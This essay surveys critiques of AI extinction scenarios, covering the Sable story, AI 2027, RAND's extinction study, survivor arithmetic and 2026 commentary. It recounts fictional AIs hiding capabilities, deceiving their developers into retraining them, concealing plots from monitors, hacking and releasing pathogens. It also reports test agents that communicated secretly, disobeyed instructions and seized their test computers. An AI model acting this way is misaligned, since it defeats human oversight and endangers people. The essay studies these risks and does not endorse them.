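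### Did the story need so much drama?

Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, thought the Sable story sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He objected most to the idea that Sable can become much more intelligent by running on more chips at once. He didn't find this especially implausible, but he knew of no existing technique like it. It also gives Yudkowsky and Soares the sudden change they expect, in which a single AI goes from safe to dangerous in one night. People with more moderate views expect many competing AIs to improve over several years. Alexander argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares think the technique is likely, they should have defended it at length, because it would be their main disagreement with everyone else, and that if they don't, they should have left it out.

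He thought most of the later twists were needless as well. Sable hacks, steals, starts a plague and charms lonely people to gain control of an economy that people would probably have handed over anyway, as they do in *AI 2027*. In his view, the authors were still answering critics from about 2005, who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI to the internet. He did not object to what happens once Sable is a superintelligence, although he puts the overall chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent.

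In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they made the company cautious so that Sable would have obstacles to get around. If Galvanic had taken no precautions, readers might have thought that Sable succeeded only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares's short answer to why the story has only one AI as smart as Sable is that this is partly realistic.

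Another reviewer, who accepts the book's thesis but would put "probably" before "dies", defended the story on similar grounds. If the AI wins even when Yudkowsky and Soares keep making its task harder, the reader can see how many chances it would have in an easier world. The reviewer also thought something like the disputed technique had begun to appear after the story was written, citing Google DeepMind's Deep Think, which explores several lines of thought at once. Deep Think is still far from 200,000 chips working as a single mind.

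AI in Context, the video project of 80,000 Hours, found that it could do without the technique when it retold the story in a 40-minute film that also had to cover the book's main arguments. The film's accompanying page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to a list of the changes. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the retelling attributes the changes mainly to a wish to keep the film simple and make Sable more like existing AI systems.

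In the book, Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 chips. It has a humanlike memory, reasons in numbers, and in 16 hours does as much thinking as a person would in about 14,000 years. In the film, Sable is many separate copies that reason in ordinary text. It also retrains itself directly, whereas in the book it has to trick Galvanic into retraining it. The film simplifies the pandemic, which comes in several waves in the book, and leaves out Sable-mini and the specialised biomedical version. It also omits Sable's decision to hide that it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

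AI in Context made these changes to show that better versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough without a breakthrough in how AI works, not to criticize the book. This partly answers Alexander but creates a new difficulty. Staff can read a system's reasoning if it is in ordinary text, so the copies in the film have to hide a plot that the book's Sable could carry on in a language nobody understood.

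### Would nobody notice?

Jakub Kraus, a journalist who writes about AI policy, thought the plot made things too easy for Sable. In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) argued that people could stop Sable at each obstacle it gets past. Galvanic's researchers could take alarm when Sable starts to think in a language their tools can't interpret. Companies could guard their models better, and laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful system writes and remembers.

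In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares had answered part of this. They write that if American laboratories refused suspicious orders, one somewhere else might accept them for a high enough price. An AI able to repair the whole internet would probably be dangerous itself. And even if people closed every obvious route, a superintelligence would find another, perhaps starting a religion or buying robots to build its own laboratory. This answer is convincing about a superintelligence, but Sable doesn't become one until the last chapter. Kraus's proposals would help most in the first few months, when Sable is still looking for computers and hasn't reached a laboratory.

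Kraus also complained that the rest of the world doesn't change as AI advances. An AI can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, yet there are no serious regulations, and hundreds of companies adopt it without asking questions. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects that an AI acting on its own might have caused it. Kraus called these assumptions "unrealistic today" and even less plausible in a world with such capable AI. Job losses, scams or an attack with a biological weapon might have alarmed people by then, and governments might have responded.

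The story gives a reason why suspicion dies down. The arrested researcher tells investigators that his AI suggested the virus, but the records show that the model he was using repeatedly warned him against it. That might satisfy the police, but it seems unlikely to satisfy every virologist, spy and AI company in the world for two or three years.

The reviewer who wanted to add "probably" agreed that many people would suspect something, and perhaps even guess the truth, but didn't expect this to change the result much. People kept putting lead in petrol for decades despite clear signs that it was harmful. Sable is also better protected than the petrol companies were, because once millions of patients rely on Sable-mini for treatment, a government that had guessed correctly would have to cut them off to act.

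Kraus also raised the possibility that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence emerges, and that they might help people resist it. In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on the human side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Kraus thought that aligning AI could be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and that alignment needn't be perfect to prevent such a conspiracy.

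### How certain the ending is

Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Most of the critical reviewers object to that degree of confidence more than to any event in the Sable story. Kraus concluded that such certainty was premature, though he thought even a small chance of extinction was arguably too high.

In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review for The Spectator, James Ball (2025) called the story "third-rate sci-fi". He accepted that AI had developed faster than people expected and that nobody fully understands how current models reach their answers. But he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had left out an essential part of their argument by not explaining why safeguards would inevitably fail and "why we would necessarily be killed." This criticism is only half fair, because the book has a chapter on why an AI with slightly wrong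 goals would prefer a world without people, and Ball doesn't engage with it. But "necessarily" does identify the hardest claim to establish, since the book's title allows no exceptions.

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar complaint about evidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that a reader would expect a book with this title to be full of evidence that everyone will die, but that it is not. They questioned the comparison with evolution, because AI training adjusts a model's internal settings much more precisely than natural selection adjusts an animal. They also argued that companies have made their models safer from one generation to the next. The three have a stake in the answer, since they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, their AI company, and began it by noting that their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world. A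 reader on LessWrong replied that progress with weak systems doesn't remove Yudkowsky's problem of the first critical try.

The philosopher Will MacAskill disagreed with the book. He considered the risk from an AI takeover high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent, and favoured combining many kinds of protection over relying on a worldwide ban. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accused him of staking humanity's survival on a single approach. It argued that it would be hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in every assumption behind that approach, which would leave at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that a worldwide ban was closer to staking everything on a single approach than his own proposal was. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't argued for a 10 per cent chance of ruin, and that he hadn't been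 arguing against one.

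## 2025 and 2026: studies and critics examine the missing steps

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a team's report on whether an AI could kill every human being if it tried. This question was narrower than the one Yudkowsky, Soares and MacAskill later argued about, which was how likely AI is to defeat humanity. Michael Vermeer, who had proposed the project, explained the reasoning in Scientific American.

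### Three ways to kill everyone

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would prove them wrong. They left aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction. They asked how an AI could use each of three dangers that many people already regard as threats to the species: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

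According to RAND, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world's nine arsenals, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. If that is right, Critch's "flash war" of 2021 would need more weapons than exist today, or more destructive ones, to kill everyone.

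Disease came closer to being a way to kill everyone. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them some other way.

Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to make that much gas without international inspectors noticing, or after they had lost the power to stop it.

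The hypothesis therefore didn't hold up completely. Vermeer concluded that killing everyone would be immensely difficult for an AI but that the idea wasn't absurd. The Sociable gave a more reassuring summary of the report, saying it found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Both can be right, because the routes that RAND didn't rule out require an AI to control laboratories or factories on a scale that none does today.

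Vermeer also wrote that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. That follows partly from the team's decision to start with weapons and hazards that an AI might use on purpose, which made an intention to cause extinction the first of their four requirements. In Critch's production web, by contrast, companies use up farmland, water and oxygen without wanting anybody dead. Greenblatt considered industrial expansion the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover. RAND's result doesn't rule out either possibility, and its third route shows that people could not adapt if something heated the planet enough.

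Vermeer opposed halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, monitoring more closely for new diseases and funding AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers and natural disasters. They would help less against an AI that already ran the inspections, as the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* presumably does by 2030.

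### Counting the survivors

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so even a very deadly event can leave a large number alive:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 830 million |
| 99 per cent | 83 million |
| 99.9 per cent | 8.3 million |
| 99.99 per cent | 830,000 |
| 99.999 per cent | 83,000 |
| 99.9999 per cent | 8,300 |

If Vermeer is right that a few thousand people could revive the species, an attack could kill 999,999 of every million people, leaving about 8,300 alive, and still not cause extinction. A lot would depend on where the survivors were. If they were spread evenly over the Earth's land, each would have an area about the size of Kuwait, and many would never meet anyone else. But people who survive by isolating themselves are likely to be in groups, on islands or at remote settlements, and a group has a much better chance of having children and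 growing food.

Somebody who survives one disease because no infected person ever came near them will probably survive others for the same reason, so using several diseases doesn't solve the attacker's problem. Three diseases that each killed 99.9 per cent of people would leave only about eight survivors if surviving one made no difference to the chance of surviving another. But if 100,000 people live out of reach, adding a fourth disease doesn't kill any of them. The attacker needs another way to reach them, which is why the drones in *AI 2027* are important even though the story mentions them only briefly. Yudkowsky's microscopic machines, if they can be built, avoid the problem by spreading through the atmosphere.

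Survivors are a much bigger obstacle for an AI that attacks early. If it kills 99.9 per cent of people while it still depends on human technicians, it has to search the world for the remaining 8.3 million while its power stations are failing. An AI that already has its own mines, factories and robots could take decades over the same search, and the survivors would have no industry to help them fight back. Survivors in the numbers shown in the table would delay that AI but wouldn't necessarily stop it from killing everyone, though it might decide that a few thousand people on remote islands weren't worth the trouble.

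For this reason, the diseases in *AI 2027* don't have to be perfect. The general point is an old one in extinction research. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review of possible causes, notes that only some global catastrophes would end the species.

### Stories that stop at "most"

Critch and Tsimerman focus on who, if anyone, meant to kill, and less on whether a catastrophe could kill the last few people. Their five classes are, in order, unintended killing and intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals and AI. A story that fits more than one class goes into the first it fits. They also borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which a killer who means to murder one person is also guilty of murdering any bystanders killed. Their drone war therefore counts as intentional, although the governments that programmed the drones never wanted to kill everyone.

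The order of the classes can hide an AI's role. In Clymer's story, an AI tricks the United States and China into a war. If that war had killed everyone, the rule would apparently have classed it as an omnicide by states, because both governments meant to kill and states come before AI on the list. That class would show which governments needed to be more careful, but not that an AI had planned the war.

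In their story about institutions, robotics companies own mines and factories and can defend themselves with robots. Foreign drones fly over one company's site, the company strikes back without permission, and its own government sends in the police and then the army. Other companies become frightened, and fighting breaks out in many countries. One company secretly prepares a disease and a vaccine for its staff, hoping to bargain for their safety. It releases the disease, the bargaining fails, and most people die over the following months. The vaccinated employees presumably survive.

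The story about individuals begins with simulated worlds in which people can commit crimes without consequences. Players compete to do the most shocking things, and joking about the destruction of humanity becomes normal. Some people come to want it for real, out of anger at past atrocities, a wish to end suffering or a desire for power. Several groups rehearse an attack in simulation until they have solved every problem, then carry it out. Their plan requires a simulation that predicts how billions of people will react. Clymer took the same kind of shortcut by having his AI test most of its diseases on computers.

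Only the last story clearly leaves nobody alive. People have agreed that highly general AI may not do anything that affects a person without that person's consent, but they let narrower systems act freely. To ensure its own survival, a narrower system that makes entertainment for a social media company sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company and obtains a copy of that company's general AI. The two systems then take over the internet. A minority of people, but more than a few per cent, accept the new rulers, and their side wins a world war. The survivors live pleasantly until the AI has quietly built an economy that needs no human workers. Then it harvests all living things, including people, for fuel and building materials.

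In the other four stories, "most", "almost all" or "most or all" people die. "Most" could leave four billion survivors. Critch and Tsimerman still count these endings as omnicide, and they write that humanity can survive only if it prevents all five kinds of omnicide. That claim is too strong, because humanity might survive an omnicide that left a few million people alive.

The decision to leave out falling births makes more sense given how slowly they would end humanity. If each generation were half the size of the one before, it would take about 20 generations, or 600 years, for humanity to shrink to 8,000 people. Even if births stopped completely tomorrow, some people would still be alive in a century. Either scenario would end in extinction, but people would have far longer to notice and respond than in any of the five stories.

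### What has to fail after the disaster

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, dated October 2026, examines the difference between killing most people and killing everyone. It describes a typical route to extinction as a chain of events: an AI-related danger has serious effects in the real world, these spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and whatever might have preserved some people or allowed them to recover also fails. Each link needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI could start a pandemic, for example, doesn't show that the pandemic would reach every island.

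Besides extinction and permanent disempowerment, the Sienickis describe a third final state, irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a future. They add that a population that can no longer have children isn't yet extinct. To get from infertility to extinction, an author must make assumptions about biology and about whether technology could restore births. This covers the case that Critch and Tsimerman left out.

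They also express the problem of control as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is people's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than control. But a widening gap can still be safe if people began with plenty of control to spare, and a constant gap can already be dangerous. As they acknowledge, nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the formula can't be used to determine when AI becomes dangerous. Its practical use is to separate prevention from recovery.

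The chain also makes it easy to see which steps each story describes in detail. *AI 2027* has many pages on how attempts to stop the AI fail, but only one sentence, about the drones, on how preservation fails. In Clymer's story, the last step doesn't happen because the AI itself chooses to preserve some people. The Sienickis don't estimate the chance of extinction. Their framework can't settle whether a superintelligence would get past the final barrier, but an author who uses it would at least have to describe that barrier.

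### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon's resignation post had 170 million views by the time *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduced it.

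A few days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Neither his warning nor the two researchers' posts explained how people would die. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) said a "whistleblower" had forecast a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup. This seems to combine Coxon's date with Hubinger's percentage. Hubinger had allowed ten years, and he hadn't left the company.

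The same article asked Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, how seriously to take such forecasts. She answered that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She also mentioned two older sets of estimates that differ widely. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In a separate study, 89 people with good forecasting records, together with other experts, gave a 2.1 per cent chance by 2100 that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. These figures are too old to be much use for judging current AI, but dividing 0.38 by 2.1 gives a rough idea of how the second group saw the missing step. They seem to have thought that fewer than one in five such catastrophes would go on to kill everyone.

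Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, questioned that step. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that Coxon could testify to what people inside the companies believed. But Marcus didn't think this made those people experts on how the world works outside their field. He argued that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, somebody would still have to explain how this led to the death of every human. He had never seen anyone who believed in that outcome explain it "with nuance and sophistication". The best attempt he knew was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he found its account of the killing weak and unconvincing.

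Marcus's "never" is a little unfair. Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt had argued in detail about why a victorious AI might or might not kill people, and RAND had studied the means. Marcus could fairly say that hardly anyone has combined the two in one account, with an AI that has a reason to kill the last survivors and a workable way to reach them. He also complained that people who predict extinction know nothing about how wars work. Clymer's story and Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy do include wars, but both cover the fighting only briefly.

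Other critics questioned the motives behind the warnings. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx compared a superintelligence turning on its makers to the plot of a science fiction film and advised readers not to trust the industry's account. The day before, the news outlet Zeteo had published an essay by Soares arguing that the threat was real and that people should act on the warning signs immediately. A commercial motive would be a reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. Such a motive is also hard to attribute to Coxon, who had just given up his job.

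Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, assumed the researchers were sincere and asked why so few people believed them. He thought the problem was their tone. Hubinger had announced a possible extinction as if it were a curious fact about his colleagues, while most people who really expected one would be terrified. Wennerberg's other example came from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November saw perhaps a 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year, whether because they were dead, enslaved, or caught up in a war or other collateral damage. Wennerberg is right that the careful wording makes it easy to mistake this for a forecast of extinction.

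Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* raised the problem of self-sufficiency, arguing that a truly intelligent system might see that destroying its own industrial support would be "self-defeating". This is a good reason to doubt a sudden attack in the next few years, but it is a weaker objection to the better-known stories, which were written with this problem in mind.

Many biologists doubted that AI could help anyone use disease to cause a catastrophe on that scale. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, disagreed, and asked his colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. He accepted that any one attempt would probably fail, as most projects in biology do, but argued that an attacker who could make enough attempts might need only one success. In Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, Smith sided with Esvelt because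 specialists in other fields, including mathematics, had been astonished by how quickly AI overtook them. Smith conceded that biology isn't mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but somebody has to test a pathogen in the physical world. Esvelt was also writing about the end of civilisation rather than human extinction, and a disease could end civilisation while leaving tens of millions of people alive.

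### "Two or three vague paragraphs"

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026), published in November, is the most direct attack on the endings. Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, has always assumed that a machine could become better than the best humans at nearly everything, and he isn't against studying AI more carefully before developing it much further. He objects that people who write extinction stories think they have finished once they have shown that a superintelligence is possible and that its goals might differ from ours. He writes that they devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and "two or three vague paragraphs" to the killing.

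His main example is *AI 2027*, which describes the killing in 57 words, so his criticism is, if anything, too mild. He thinks the story treats the physical world as something an AI could hack like a computer. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is, and somebody would probably notice preparations for an attack on every continent.

The first objection is stronger against a story that ends within weeks, such as Branwen's, than against *AI 2027*, where the AI takes two years. Kaveh can still object that two years is too short, and the robot numbers in *AI 2027* give him some support.

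His second objection depends on who might notice the weapons. By 2030 in the story, no human institution can act independently of the AI, so the AI doesn't have to hide them from a well-informed health service. But a single doctor, hobbyist or suspicious official might still raise the alarm in time.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also argues for examining the steps. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers studying environmental predictions of catastrophe. They learned to check the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise-looking figure. They found that new dangers usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that useful precautions tend to be more readily available. Experience with earlier technologies is a reasonable place to start, but it is a less reliable guide to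 a technology that might make its own plans, a possibility to which the authors give little credence.

Scott Alexander has defended leaving the details out. In Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, he imagines a man who doubts that the CIA could kill him and demands an example. When the man hears that an agent could shoot him in the chest, he says he will wear a bulletproof vest and is now invincible. They then argue about the quality of vests, although the real problem is that the CIA is his enemy. Alexander fears that any specific story about AI will lead to a similar argument.

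The example works because people already know a good deal about what intelligence agencies can do. Nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligence. The AI in these stories also has to kill 8.3 billion people, including those in hiding, rather than the one man the CIA has to kill in the example. An AI that could kill anyone it chose might still be unable to kill everyone, particularly if it had to finish before its electricity ran out.

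Alexander then offers three routes. In the first, an AI could release a biological weapon, but its data centres would soon stop, so it would need very strange goals not to care about its own survival. In the second, an AI could use self-copying nanomachines to kill people and keep its industry going. Such machines might be thousands of years beyond present technology, or physically impossible, though he points to living things as evidence that something similar can exist. In the third, which he says *AI 2027* follows, the AI waits while people hand over their work to it. This route needs the least new technology and gives people the most time to find out what is happening.

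### Many paths through one step

Having several routes helps the argument only under certain conditions. Suppose an AI has five independent ways to kill everyone, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 67 per cent. A critic who ruled out one of them would lower that chance only to about 59 per cent. This is why writers such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that their story isn't a prediction, aren't much troubled when somebody finds a flaw in it.

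But suppose all five routes require the AI to hide its preparations from everyone who could stop it, and it has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The total then can't exceed 30 per cent, even if the author adds a hundred more routes with the same requirement. If each route has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding once the AI has hidden its preparations, the total is 30 per cent of 67 per cent, or about 20 per cent.

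The routes in these stories share some steps. Alexander notes that his nanomachines, like his biological weapon, would start in a biology laboratory, so good laboratory security would make both routes harder. Any deliberate killing also requires an AI that wants people dead or doesn't mind killing them, and Christiano and Greenblatt doubted that this was as certain as Soares believed. An AI that wants to outlive its victims has to become self-sufficient and deal with the people who isolate themselves, whichever weapon it uses.

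This doesn't refute anyone who thinks the shared steps are nearly certain. If a superintelligence had a 99 per cent chance of hiding its plans, the limit would be 99 per cent, and having many routes would again bring the total close to it. Yudkowsky's confidence therefore has to come from his beliefs about superintelligence in general, because the number of possible weapons adds little. The arithmetic also applies to defence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the Sienickis warn that people who block one pathway lower the risk from it, but must look for other routes and shared weaknesses before concluding that they are safer overall.

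People who compare the struggle to chess are in effect arguing that a superintelligence would get past every shared step. Kaveh answers that the physical world differs from a chessboard. Chess players can see every piece and know all the rules, and their moves take no materials. An AI planning to kill everyone might not know where all the people are, how its disease will behave or whether a shipment will arrive. Starting resources also matter, since even a very strong player can lose after giving up enough pieces at the beginning. And a chess player wins by trapping one king, usually with many other pieces still on the board, while an AI that wanted extinction would have to kill every person.

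The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument in an exchange with Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that extends from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world must come from observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will pass humans at some point. He thinks his argument requires nothing more philosophically complicated.

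This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't become much more intelligent than people. Pinker's point about experiments matters more for the endings, because it affects how quickly an AI could develop a new weapon and how many failed tests people might see. A more intelligent system would presumably need fewer experiments and learn more from each. It could also wait, as in Alexander's third route, and let people looking for new medicines run many of the experiments for it. The chess comparison is therefore more convincing for an AI that people have already given their laboratories and factories than for one that has just escaped onto the internet.

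Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, looked for evidence about the early steps in a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They communicated secretly, disobeyed instructions and ended up controlling the computers that ran their test. In three lectures the following November, Christiano argued that this was almost the course a takeover attempt would follow, except mainly that the agents didn't regard people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* found little sign that the agents had acted of their own volition. On either reading, the agents cooperated against their instructions, so Ngo's old question about why separate systems would act together is somewhat less of a problem for the stories than it was in 2019.

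Christiano's second lecture covered how a takeover might unfold and the advantages AI could have in hacking, politics, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He warned that an out-of-control group of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. This warning is about who governs, so it would be just as urgent if nobody ever worked out how an AI could reach people on the most remote islands.
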